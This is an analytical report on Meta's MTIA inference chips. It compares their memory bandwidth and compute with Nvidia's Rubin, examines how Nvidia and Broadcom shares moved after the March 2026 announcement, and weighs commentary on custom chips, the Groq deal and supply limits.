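### Two figures that are easy to misread

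Meta reports a 25-fold rise in compute from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but this compares the MTIA 500's speed in four-bit numbers with the MTIA 300's speed in eight-bit numbers (30 ÷ 1.2). Meta's post discloses this in brackets, which The Decoder and Tom's Hardware left out when they repeated the figure. With eight-bit numbers (FP8) on both chips, the gain is about 8-fold (10 ÷ 1.2), and it is about the same in BF16. The remaining factor of three comes from the switch to four-bit numbers, which benefits Meta only on models that still give good answers at that precision.

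The "doubled" memory of the MTIA 450 refers to bandwidth, which rose from 9.2 terabytes per second on the MTIA 400 to 18.4. Capacity stayed at 288 gigabytes, so the chip can read its memory twice as fast but can't hold a larger model. Capacity grows only with the MTIA 500, for which Meta gave a range. The top of that range, 512 gigabytes, depends on HBM development going as expected, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta Outlines New MTIA Accelerator Roadmap for its Next-Gen AI Compute Mix*.

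Meta did not name the type of memory, but heise online took the doubled speed at unchanged capacity as a sign of a new generation, possibly HBM4. This is plausible, since an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, up from 1,024 in the previous generation. Nvidia's Rubin uses HBM4. If the MTIA 450 does too, Meta and Nvidia depend on the same few memory makers for the most important part of both chips, and Tan's statement on 4 March that Broadcom had secured its HBM supply matters more for the MTIA 450 than any of the specifications in the table.

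### Why memory speed limits text generation

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that the model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model takes in the whole request at once. The chip has thousands of tokens to work on in parallel, and its calculating speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In the second, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

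At every decode step the chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory again, so a step can't be shorter than the time needed to read those bytes:

time per step ≥ bytes of weights read per step ÷ bandwidth

Turning this over gives the highest possible speed:

steps per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per step

A model with 70 billion parameters stored in four bits, or half a byte, each has 35 gigabytes of weights. The MTIA 400 reads 9,200 gigabytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 263 times per second (9,200 ÷ 35). The MTIA 450 can do so about 526 times and the MTIA 500 about 789. For a single user, each read of the weights yields one token, so these are also the most tokens per second the user could receive from one chip.

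At this speed, the chip uses almost none of its computing capacity. Each parameter needs about two calculations per token, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025). At 263 steps per second, the MTIA 400 performs about 37 trillion calculations per second, or 0.3% of its four-bit peak. Output would double if the bandwidth doubled, but a higher peak would not increase it.

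This explains why Meta increased memory bandwidth more than compute. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) similarly argues that, during decode, a watt used to read memory yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. From the MTIA 400 to the 450, bandwidth per watt rises from 7.7 to 13.1 gigabytes per second, while FP8 compute per watt stays the same because power and FP8 speed both rise by a sixth.

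GPU makers historically favoured calculation speed over memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. No GPU or TPU had yet been designed only for language-model inference, they add, and Meta was aiming to fill that gap.

### Naji's comparison with Rubin

Sebastien Naji, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, found that Nvidia's Rubin had about four times the compute of the MTIA 400 and twice that of the MTIA 450, but that Meta's chips were competitive on memory.

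Nvidia's specifications broadly support this, with some adjustments. Nvidia announced Rubin in January with 50 PFLOPS for inference, 288 gigabytes of HBM and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026). Nvidia now lists the bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* had earlier relayed a report that Nvidia cut the target to about 20 terabytes per second after memory makers struggled to reach the original speed. The next table divides Rubin's figures by those of Meta's chips, so a number above one means Rubin's is higher.

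| | Rubin | Compared with MTIA 400 | Compared with MTIA 450 | Compared with MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit compute, sparse | 50 PFLOPS | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Four-bit compute, dense | 35 PFLOPS | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Eight-bit compute | 17.5 PFLOPS | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 16-bit compute | 4 PFLOPS | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6–0.8 |
| HBM bandwidth, January | 22 TB/s | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
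| HBM bandwidth, current | 19.2 TB/s | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Naji's "four times" and "twice" match Nvidia's 50 PFLOPS figure for Rubin. Nvidia labels that figure sparse, meaning the chip reaches it only when it can skip some multiplications by zero. The dense figure of 35 PFLOPS counts every multiplication. Meta published only one four-bit figure per chip and did not call it sparse, so the dense figure is probably the fairer comparison. Rubin's dense figure is about three times the MTIA 400's and less than twice the MTIA 450's.

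On memory, Naji's description fits the MTIA 450 and 500 better than the 400, which has as much memory as Rubin but reads it less than half as fast. In the formula for the 35-gigabyte model, Rubin reaches about 629 steps per second at its January bandwidth and 549 at its current one. The MTIA 450 reaches 526, which was 16% below Rubin when Meta announced the chip and is now 4% below, only because Rubin's bandwidth fell.

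Meta's claim that the MTIA 450 would have much more bandwidth than "existing leading commercial products" was true when Meta announced the chip, but would no longer be true of the best GPU on sale by its planned deployment in early 2027. Tom's Hardware took those products to be Nvidia's H100 and H200, which were older than Blackwell. The claim holds against Blackwell too, since even the MTIA 400 had more bandwidth. But Nvidia planned to produce Rubin in volume from the second half of 2026. AMD also lists 23.3 terabytes per second and 432 gigabytes of memory for its MI455X, more than the MTIA 450 on both counts. Of Meta's four chips, only the MTIA 500 has a clear lead in bandwidth over Rubin, of 44% at Nvidia's current figure, and Rubin will be about a year old when the MTIA 500 arrives.

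### What the formula leaves out

A real service rarely runs one request at a time. In batching, a chip reads the weights once and uses them for many requests in the same step. The reading time stays the same while the calculations multiply, until calculation becomes the slower of the two. Erdil gives the batch size at which they take equally long:

batch size = (bytes per parameter × calculations per second) ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

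With four-bit numbers, this comes to about 285 requests for the MTIA 450 and 456 for Rubin, using Rubin's dense speed and current bandwidth. Above 285 requests, a bigger batch no longer increases the MTIA 450's tokens per second, but Rubin's keep rising until about 456. So Rubin's extra compute does help with short requests in large batches.

While it writes, a model keeps a cache of stored results for all the earlier text in each conversation, and the chip has to read this cache at every step as well as the weights. Requests can share the weights but not the cache, so each added request gives the chip more to read. *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of decode speed by Nvidia researchers (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), therefore adds the cache of the whole batch to the weights before dividing by bandwidth. For Llama 405B, a large Meta model, it calculates a cache of 15.75 gigabytes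 for one user with 64,000 tokens of context, and 504 gigabytes for 32 such users.

The table shows how this affects the comparison, using the same 35-gigabyte model in three hypothetical situations. The second column has one request with little context. The third has 100 requests with 2 gigabytes of cache each, so the chip reads 235 gigabytes per step. The last has 1,000 requests so short that their cache is negligible. All figures are theoretical maximums for one chip, in tokens per second across all users.

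| | One short request | 100 long requests | 1,000 short requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | 263 | 3,900 | 86,000 |
| MTIA 450 | 526 | 7,800 | 150,000 |
| MTIA 500 | 789 | 11,700 | 214,000 |
| Rubin, current bandwidth | 549 | 8,200 | 250,000 |

With long requests, the MTIA 450 nearly equals Rubin and the MTIA 500 beats it by more than 40%. With many short requests, Rubin produces two thirds more than the MTIA 450 and also beats the MTIA 500. Whether Meta's chips "compete on memory" in a way that takes business from Nvidia therefore depends on the requests Meta serves. Long conversations and models that reason at length before answering favour Meta's design, while prefill favours Nvidia's because it needs mostly calculation.

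Large models don't fit on one chip. Llama 405B with eight-bit weights needs more than 400 gigabytes, so Meta would have to split it between at least two MTIA 450s. Splitting a model lets the chips read its weights in parallel, but they must pause to combine their results. Davies and colleagues assume three pauses per layer of the model, each lasting 1.5 microseconds when there are more than 16 chips. If the 35-gigabyte model has 80 layers, the pauses add up to 360 microseconds per token. Thirty-two MTIA 450s could read the weights in 59 microseconds, so they would spend most of their time waiting and would deliver about 2,400 tokens per second to one user, compared with almost 17,000 under the simple formula.

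The links between chips therefore matter nearly as much as the memory. Rubin's links have 1.5 times the bandwidth of Meta's, although the published figures suggest three times. Meta lists 1.2 terabytes per second within a group of 72 chips, and Nvidia announced 3.6 for Rubin, also in groups of 72, but Meta counts traffic in one direction and Nvidia counts both. Meta's figure is 2.4 by Nvidia's method. Neither company's figure measures latency, the delay before data arrives, which Ma and Patterson consider more important than link bandwidth for the small messages of decode.

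Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the formula must use the bytes actually read in each step, which may be 35 gigabytes even if the model is much larger. In a batch, different requests use different parts of the model, so the chip reads more of it than any single request uses.

This kind of calculation has some predictive value despite its gaps. Erdil used a version that includes batching and the delays between chips, and found that the fastest commercial services for two Llama models ran within a factor of two of the predicted maximum. Those services used Nvidia GPUs with mature software. No comparable test existed for MTIA, so it was unknown how much of the chips' theoretical speed Meta would achieve in practice.

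### What Meta did not publish

Meta called MTIA "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose chips for its own workloads, but in March it gave no figures for the new generations to support this. It did not publish their prices, production volumes, or measured speed on a named language model. It also did not publish the cost of answering a request, which determines whether an MTIA chip should replace a GPU.

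If both chips reached their maximum in the situations above, an MTIA 450 would save Meta money on many short requests only if owning and running it cost less than 60% as much as a Rubin GPU. For the long requests, it would have to cost less than 96% as much. Meta avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, and that saving could easily cover the smaller gap and might cover the larger one, though Meta has to pay Broadcom and bear the design costs. It saves nothing on memory, because the MTIA 450 has as much HBM as Rubin does. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025.

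The missing prices and volumes matter just as much for Broadcom. A gigawatt could power at most about 714,000 MTIA 450s. If Broadcom received $10 billion per gigawatt, the average implied by Tan's figures, it would receive at least $14,000 for each chip and its networking. At Rasgon's $20 billion, it would receive at least $28,000. The number of chips per gigawatt also falls as each chip draws more power, from 833,000 MTIA 400s to 588,000 MTIA 500s. Broadcom would need 42% more revenue from each MTIA 500 than from each MTIA 400 to keep the same revenue per gigawatt.

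## How Nvidia and Broadcom shares moved after the announcement

Nvidia's shares rose 0.7% on the day Meta announced its chips, and Broadcom's fell 0.3%. These moves were the opposite of what we would expect if investors had thought MTIA would hurt Nvidia and help Broadcom, but both were too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. Both stocks then fell for two days, Broadcom sharply on the second, while the war with Iran was pushing the market down.

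### When investors learned of the chips

Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) is time-stamped 2 p.m. UTC on Wednesday 11 March, which was 10 a.m. in New York, half an hour after the market opened. Investors had six hours to trade on the news that day, so any prompt reaction should appear in the change between the closing prices on 10 and 11 March.

Nvidia fell 1.6% on 12 March, the day Barron's discussed what the chips meant for the company. Mistaking that date for the date of the announcement would make the fall look like a reaction to the chips, although the S&P 500 fell almost as much that day.

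### Closing prices from 10 to 13 March

The share prices in this table come from Stock Alarm (2026), and the S&P 500 levels come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/13/2026* (2026) and its reports for the preceding days. The chip fund is the VanEck Semiconductor ETF (Stoculator, *VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH) NASDAQ*, 2026), which holds shares in large chip companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. Brackets show the change from the previous close.

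| | 10 March | 11 March | 12 March | 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $184.77 | $186.03 (+0.68%) | $183.14 (−1.55%) | $180.25 (−1.58%) |
| Broadcom | $342.58 | $341.57 (−0.29%) | $335.97 (−1.64%) | $322.16 (−4.11%) |
| Meta | $654.07 | $654.86 (+0.12%) | $638.18 (−2.55%) | $613.71 (−3.83%) |
| Chip fund | $397.33 | $401.03 (+0.93%) | $388.13 (−3.22%) | $387.33 (−0.21%) |
| S&P 500 | 6,781.48 | 6,775.80 (−0.08%) | 6,672.62 (−1.52%) | 6,632.19 (−0.61%) |

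Most of Nvidia's gain on 11 March came before the news. The shares opened at $185.91, $1.14 above the previous close, and added only another 12 cents by the close. The chip fund also opened 0.7% higher, so whatever lifted Nvidia overnight had lifted other chip companies too.

The most likely cause is the results that Oracle, a cloud computing company, published after the close on 10 March. Its shares were up 12% at 10:30 the next morning, according to *Stock Market Update*, after it reported accelerating demand from AI and gave an upbeat revenue forecast. Oracle needs AI chips to meet that demand, so its forecast was good news for chip suppliers.

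Broadcom opened one cent above its previous close and lost about a dollar during the day. Meta's shares rose 0.1%. They should have risen more if investors had decided on 11 March that the new chips would save Meta a lot of money.

Stocks moved more in the half hour after the news than the closing prices suggest. *Stock Market Update* put the S&P 500 at 6,804 at 10:05 and 6,775 by 10:30, a fall of 0.4%. Some of the market's largest companies were giving up their early gains, and Nvidia may have been one of them. But the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Nasdaq composite fell by about as much, which suggests a general decline more than worry about one chip supplier. Confirming this would require minute-by-minute prices for Nvidia. Even at its lowest price of the day, Nvidia was only 0.2% below its previous close.

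Trading volume was also low. Investors traded 145 million Nvidia shares on 11 March, 22% fewer than the daily average since 21 January. They traded 20 million Broadcom shares, according to Stock Alarm, 26% fewer than the average over the same period. Important news usually increases trading because investors who disagree about what it means trade with each other.

### Abnormal returns on 11 March

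Removing the market's effect from a share's return requires an estimate of the share's beta and alpha. The estimates cover the 34 trading days from 21 January to 10 March and use the S&P 500 fund prices listed by Stoculator (2026) for the market's return. Nvidia's estimated beta is 2.28 and its estimated alpha is 0.14% a day. Broadcom's estimated beta is 1.72 and its estimated alpha is 0.11% a day.

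The S&P 500 fell 0.084% on 11 March. For Nvidia, the calculation is:

expected return = 0.14% + 2.28 × (−0.084%) = −0.05%

abnormal return = 0.68% − (−0.05%) = 0.73%

For Broadcom:

expected return = 0.11% + 1.72 × (−0.084%) = −0.03%

abnormal return = −0.29% − (−0.03%) = −0.26%

Both shares' abnormal returns on 11 March were well within their normal daily range. Over the same 34 days, the standard deviation of the abnormal return was 1.9 percentage points for Nvidia and 2.1 for Broadcom. As a rule of thumb, a share's abnormal return is within one standard deviation of zero on about two days in three. On 11 March, Nvidia's was 0.4 standard deviations from zero and Broadcom's was 0.1. Nvidia had a larger abnormal return, up or down, than on 11 March on more than half of the 34 days, and Broadcom did on 30 of them.

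The betas are estimated from only 34 days, so one day can change them considerably. On 6 February the S&P 500 fund rose 1.9%, Nvidia 7.9% and Broadcom 7.2%. Without that day, Nvidia's beta drops to about 1.8 and Broadcom's to about 1.2. This hardly matters for 11 March, because the market barely moved that day. Even using a beta of 1.5 for Nvidia, as in the rough estimates of earlier reactions, would change its abnormal return by less than 0.1 percentage points.

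Leaving out the days after Nvidia's and Broadcom's quarterly results, when big moves are normal, lowers the spread only to about 1.7 points for Nvidia and 1.8 for Broadcom. Options Analysis Suite's *AVGO Options History* (2026) puts Broadcom's volatility in March at 36.9% a year, or about 2.3% a day, before removing the effect of the overall market's moves.

Both shares did worse than the chip fund, which rose 0.93% on 11 March. Nvidia also rose, but trailed the fund by 0.25 percentage points, and Broadcom trailed it by 1.2 points. Broadcom's gap was not unusual, as it was at least that wide on 10 of the next 25 trading days.

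### How large a reaction would have shown up

The chips could have affected how investors valued the companies even though no clear reaction was found. Nvidia's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a move would have had to reach about 3.7% to be confidently distinguished from noise. Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion at the time, so a move of that size would have changed its value by roughly $165 billion, more than Meta's entire planned capital spending for 2026.

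If investors had concluded that MTIA would reduce Nvidia's annual profit by $2 billion, and had valued each dollar of annual profit at $25, Nvidia's market value would have fallen by $50 billion, or 1.1%. Investors would have been treating Meta's chips as a serious threat, yet a one-day fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from the stock's ordinary daily movements.

Broadcom is the smaller company, so the same amount of business matters more to its share price, but its threshold is still about 4%. Its rise on 5 March, after Hock Tan forecast more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue, easily passed it. Nvidia's abnormal return of about −4% in November 2025, when investors learned that Meta might buy Google's TPUs, would just pass Nvidia's threshold. Investors had therefore reacted visibly to two other pieces of custom-chip news within the previous four months. A smaller reaction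 to the MTIA announcement in March was to be expected, because they already knew about MTIA.

### The sell-off on 12 March

Extending the measurement to 13 March adds two days in which investors had much more to worry about than Meta's chips.

| Abnormal return (percentage points) | 11 March | 12 March | 13 March | Three-day total | Normal three-day spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +0.7 | +1.8 | −0.3 | +2.2 | 3.2 |
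| Broadcom | −0.3 | +0.9 | −3.2 | −2.6 | 3.6 |

The normal three-day spread is the daily standard deviation times the square root of three, because independent daily moves partly cancel out. Both totals are smaller than that spread.

Higher oil prices caused most of the stock market's fall on 12 March. Reuters' *Wall St ends sharply lower as intensifying Iran war, soaring crude prompt* (2026) reported that Iranian strikes on two tankers helped push US crude up 9.7%. Investors feared that inflation would keep interest rates high. Ryan Detrick, a strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, told Reuters that investors had a "sell first, ask questions later type of mentality". Barchart's *Stocks Slump on Iran War and Credit Woes* reported that Morgan Stanley and another manager had also limited withdrawals from private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system.

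Chip shares fell more than most other shares. Barchart listed Intel down more than 5%, and AMD, Micron and Marvell down more than 3%. Nvidia and Broadcom fell about half as much as the chip fund. Any effect of Meta's announcement is hard to distinguish, because companies with no connection to MTIA lost more than the two it was supposed to affect. Trading in Broadcom was still light, with volume 19% below average, according to MarketBeat.

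The market moved so much that day that Nvidia's positive abnormal return depends on the choice of beta, so it is not evidence that the Meta news helped the stock. A beta of 2.28 implies that Nvidia should have fallen 3.3%, but it fell only 1.6%. With a beta of 1.5 and no alpha, the abnormal return shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7, and with a beta of 1 it disappears.

### Broadcom's fall on 13 March

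Broadcom's 4.1% drop on Friday was the largest move in the four days, and the broad market accounts for less than a quarter of it. The rest, an abnormal return of −3.2%, was about one and a half times the normal daily spread. Broadcom had an abnormal return at least as large on three of the 34 days before the announcement, so Friday's was unusual but not extraordinary.

It is unclear why Broadcom and Nvidia shares were weak. An hour before the close, *Stock Market Update* listed them among several weak large chipmakers, while the data-storage companies Sandisk and Western Digital were up 7% and 6% and the main chip index was almost flat. Investors were therefore not selling every company that benefits from AI spending.

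A delayed reaction to MTIA seems unlikely, since more of the chips should mean more revenue for Broadcom. Investors also had almost three trading days to respond before Friday's close, and large companies' shares usually react to public news within minutes or hours. An investor could still have studied the specifications and decided that Broadcom would earn less per chip than expected, but prices alone can't show that.

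Meta's own shares fell 3.8% the same day, according to Stock Alarm, so another possible explanation is that investors became worried about Meta's finances or spending plans and sold its suppliers' shares too. But Nvidia, which also counted Meta among its biggest customers, fell only 1.6%.

Investors were also waiting for Nvidia's annual conference, where Jensen Huang was due to speak on Monday 16 March. Some may have put off buying or selling until they knew what Nvidia would announce. From Monday, any reaction to Meta's chips would be mixed with the reaction to Nvidia's own, so Friday is the practical cutoff for measuring it. Nvidia rose 1.6% on Monday, recovering all of Friday's loss.

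### The falls in the press

Barron's reported on 12 March that Nvidia and Broadcom were each down 0.6% before the market opened. That is about a third of Nvidia's normal daily spread, even before adjusting for the market's overall move. The equal fall in Broadcom is more informative, since its shares should have held up better if investors were selling Nvidia because Meta would buy more chips designed with Broadcom. Both shares then opened about 1.1% lower, and the chip fund opened 1.4% lower.

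Nvidia lost 3.1% in the two trading days after the announcement, slightly less than the 3.4% the chip fund lost.

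## What March commentary said about Nvidia and the shift to inference

Nvidia's shares had moved sideways for six months when Meta announced its chips. On 12 March, Adam Clark of Barron's linked the stall to worry about competition as AI computing shifts from training to inference. Nvidia's sceptics expect inference to outgrow training. They argue that inference suits specialised chips and that the largest buyers can afford to design their own, so Nvidia will either sell less or have to accept lower prices. Billy Duberstein of the Motley Fool, which publishes investment advice, replied on 15 March in *Meta Platforms Just Unveiled Its New AI Chips*, which J2T republished. He accepted that competition was growing but thought Nvidia's shareholders "shouldn't necessarily panic".

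Gene Munster, co-founder of Deepwater Asset Management, instead attributed the stalled shares to a "wall of worry" that overall AI spending would slow in 2027, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026). Earlier price moves suggest that investors feared both a slowdown and a shift to custom chips. In November, Nvidia fell and Broadcom rose after news that Meta might buy Google's TPUs, which fits a shift to custom chips. On 26 February, both fell after Nvidia reported strong results, which fits a fear of lower spending. Meta's MTIA announcement is relevant only to the fear about custom chips.

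### Inference is growing faster than training

The consulting firm Deloitte expected inference to account for about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, according to Tech Brew's *Meta's chip shot*. Jensen Huang agreed that inference was taking over, telling Nvidia's annual conference on 16 March that "the inference inflection has arrived", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). Newer models that reason at length before answering, and AI agents that use software tools over many steps, produce far more tokens than a simple chatbot.

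Huang estimated that the computing needed for a piece of work had risen about 10,000-fold in two years and usage perhaps 100-fold, for a combined increase of about a million-fold. He called that combined figure "the feeling that we all have", so it is an impression rather than a measurement.

Training can grow even as inference takes a larger share of computing. Suppose the industry does 100 units of computing, half of it training. If the total doubles the next year and inference takes two thirds, training still grows from 50 units to 67. Nvidia could therefore sell more chips for training, and the shift would hurt it only if the company did worse in inference than it had in training.

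Fortune (2025) described inference as the point where AI stops being a sunk cost and starts to earn revenue, which pressures companies to make each answer cheaper and faster.

### Tan's argument for specialised chips

Hock Tan made the technical case against GPUs on Broadcom's 4 March earnings call, in remarks that Duberstein quoted at length. "The one-size-fits-all general-purpose GPU gets you only that far," Tan said. According to Tan, a GPU is designed for dense matrix multiplication, or multiplying large, full tables of numbers. Mixture-of-experts models also have to sort tokens, send them to the right part of the model and do many smaller multiplications. A GPU handles these tasks with kernels, small programs that direct its general circuits. Tan argued that circuits built for these tasks would be more efficient.

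He added that a customer could order separate chips for training and inference, and that he saw such plans at all five of Broadcom's XPU customers. He expected XPUs to "eventually be more the choice".

Meta's chips support part of this. The MTIA 300 has separate engines for network traffic because recommendation models need them, and the MTIA 450 doubles memory bandwidth because text generation needs it. But Tan offered no measurements in these remarks, and Broadcom stood to gain from every workload that moved to an XPU. According to CRN, he said Nvidia was "by no means letting down their guard" and argued that customers therefore needed the best possible partner to keep up.

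Huang had answered the same argument in August 2025, when Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether the market might move towards custom chips. Huang said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that many such projects start but very few reach production, and that the models keep changing. A company that builds circuits for one kind of model is betting that the model will still be in use when the chip arrives, usually two years or more later. A GPU can run a new kind of model after a software change.

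Huang also stood to gain from his answer, but Meta's history supports him. The company dropped one inference chip in 2022 and had reportedly just cancelled Olympus. Meta's plan to release a new chip every six months reduces the risk of a wrong bet but doesn't remove it. Specialisation looks safest where it serves a need that most language models share, such as reading a lot of memory for every token, and riskier where it depends on the details of this year's models.

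### Nvidia's Groq deal

Nvidia had already agreed, on 24 December 2025, to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for very fast inference, and to use it in future products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Nvidia also hired Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and several colleagues. Groq stayed independent and could license its technology to others. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) noted that such deals avoid much of the antitrust scrutiny that an acquisition attracts.

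Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, gave CNBC the $20 billion price usually cited for Nvidia's deal with Groq. A March news report carried by LexisNexis put the price at $17 billion. Either figure is well over twice Groq's earlier valuation, which Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) put at nearly $7 billion.

Groq's chip stores a model's weights in memory on the chip itself, which the processor can read much faster than HBM but which holds much less. Huang put its capacity at 500 megabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for a Rubin GPU, so it takes 576 Groq chips to hold as much as one Rubin. A model with a trillion parameters, at four bits each, would need 1,000 Groq chips for its weights alone.

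Nvidia's solution is to divide the work between Rubin GPUs and Groq chips. The GPUs process the request and hold the cache of earlier text. At each decode step they also perform attention, the part of the calculation that uses that cache. The Groq chips do the rest of the step, which depends mainly on reading weights quickly.

Huang said Nvidia needed Groq chips because its rack of 72 linked GPUs "runs out of steam" for lack of bandwidth when serving a user at 1,000 tokens per second. He claimed that adding them would raise output 35-fold at the fastest and most expensive level of service. He recommended Rubin alone for customers who mostly wanted high volume, and suggested that those with a lot of coding work add Groq chips to about a quarter of the data centre.

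Duberstein thought the deal might mean that Nvidia expected demand for chips other than GPUs. The deal is better evidence for Tan's technical argument than Tan's own statements, because Nvidia spent billions on an alternative to the GPU despite its strong interest in defending it. But the deal also weakens the conclusion that Nvidia will lose the business, since Nvidia can now sell the specialised chip too. Huang promised shipments around the third quarter of 2026, and in August Nvidia said the system was in full production.

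However, MTIA competes mainly with Rubin, not the Groq chips. The Groq chips are for customers who will pay extra for very fast responses, whereas Meta gives most of its AI features away to billions of users and needs cheap responses in bulk. Huang himself recommends Rubin for that kind of work.

### Which customers can design their own chips

Huang told the conference that the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centres, provided 60% of Nvidia's business. The other 40% came from regional cloud companies, governments, manufacturers and many others. Few of these customers could justify the cost of designing their own AI chips.

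Not all of the 60% is at risk, either. Cloud companies buy some of those GPUs to rent to customers who have already written their software for Nvidia's platform, and an in-house chip is a poor substitute for those customers. Nvidia's sales to Meta are unusually exposed because Meta buys chips mainly to run its own services, so it can change hardware without making customers rewrite their software. Huang argued that even this internal work was shifting in Nvidia's favor, as recommendation systems came to resemble large language models. Meta was designing the MTIA 400 and its successors for the same change.

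A company that designs its own chips may keep buying Nvidia's. Amazon has made its Trainium AI chips since 2020, yet its cloud division is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

### Duberstein's reply

Duberstein made a similar point about Meta, which had agreed a month earlier to install millions of Nvidia's GPUs. He added that Nvidia had a strong lead in training and that spending on training would keep growing. He argued that demand for AI computing was rising so fast that new inference chips would be "incremental and not displace Nvidia GPUs".

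Duberstein or his clients held shares in Broadcom and Meta, according to the disclosure under the article. The Motley Fool held shares in Meta and Nvidia and recommended all three stocks. The disclosure lists no Nvidia holding for Duberstein, so he was not simply defending his own investment. Still, the idea that all three companies would do well suited his financial interests and his publisher's.

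His evidence from Meta is weaker than it looks. The February agreement contained no contractual obligation to buy, and it came before Meta had installed any of the chips it designed for generative AI. Duberstein suggested that Meta might use Nvidia for language models and its own chips for older services such as Facebook. That describes the MTIA 300 well, but Meta designed the MTIA 450 and 500 mainly for generative AI inference, the work he assigned to Nvidia. (He also mistook the MTIA 450's doubled memory bandwidth for doubled capacity.)

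Other commentators agreed with him about demand. Gaurav Gupta, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Tech Brew that Meta's chips challenged Nvidia "to some extent", but that the market was growing enough to leave "plenty of opportunity for all". Finimize's *Meta's Homegrown AI Chips Are Coming In A Rapid Cadence* (2026) called custom chips a "second supply chain" that would not cut purchases overnight, and predicted that competition would build slowly.

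Growth in demand protects Nvidia's revenue but not its market share. KinNgai Chan of Summit Insights, quoted in the LexisNexis report, put Nvidia's share at roughly 90% in both training and inference and expected it to start falling in 2027, as in-house chips gained scale. (The 90% is hard to reconcile with the amount of work Google does on TPUs, unless it covers only chips sold to other companies.) If the market doubled and Nvidia's share fell from 90% to 75%, its revenue would still rise by two thirds. Its share would have to fall to 45% before revenue stopped growing. Duberstein and Chan could therefore both be right. There was no sign of a decline by June, when Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia was extending its dominance in inference.

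The companies' own forecasts in March also pointed to growth and a smaller share. Huang told the conference that he expected "at least" $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). His previous figure was $500 billion, but Fortune (2026) warned that the increase was not really a doubling. The earlier figure covered 2025 and 2026, according to VectorShift's record of Nvidia's November call, and the new one extended a year further.

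If the 2025 and 2026 total was still $500 billion, the other $500 billion would come in 2027. Tan had forecast more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue for Broadcom that year, so Nvidia's figure would be about five times Broadcom's. In the most recently reported quarter, Nvidia's $68 billion of revenue was about eight times Broadcom's $8.4 billion from AI. The comparison is rough because both forecasts were minimums and the two companies count different products, but it shows how Nvidia could sell far more than before and still lose market share to custom chips.

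Competition could also reduce Nvidia's profit on each sale, but buyers with their own chips had not yet forced down its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products. That margin was 75.2% in the quarter to January, according to VectorShift, and 75.0% in the quarter to July, according to Nvidia.

In August Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027. It blamed soaring memory prices and announced increases in its own prices. The margin could fall even if customers had gained no bargaining power. Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100 that costs $25 to make. If memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still earns $75, but its margin drops from 75% to 71.4%.

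### When power or memory is scarce

Duberstein's argument assumes that the industry can build and power more of both kinds of chip. But Huang stressed the limits on power, telling the conference that "a one gigawatt factory will never become two." Any power Meta uses for MTIA chips is therefore unavailable for GPUs.

While Nvidia's GPUs are in short supply, another customer with a powered building will take any that Meta does not want, so Nvidia does not lose the sale. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, although its customers' own forecasts implied that revenue would double. It expected the shortage to last at least until that fiscal year ends in January 2028. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) called the gap between those growth rates the most important fact in the results for corporate buyers.

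A shortage of parts is more dangerous for Nvidia, because the same parts can go into MTIA chips or Nvidia's. An MTIA 450 has as much HBM as a Rubin. If a third of each gigawatt goes to cooling, servers and networking, the rest can power about 476,000 MTIA 450s. Nvidia expects to install about 1.5 million GPUs in a 4.25-gigawatt project in Portsmouth, or about 353,000 per gigawatt. The HBM in one gigawatt of MTIA 450s could therefore supply about 1.3 gigawatts of Rubin GPUs.

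If HBM supply were the only thing limiting Nvidia's sales, each gigawatt of MTIA chips could reduce them by more than a gigawatt. This is a worst case because it assumes that both companies' chips use the same type of memory and that Nvidia could have bought Broadcom's supply. Advanced packaging raises the same problem. Nvidia's Groq chips partly avoid these limits because they store weights without HBM and Samsung makes them.

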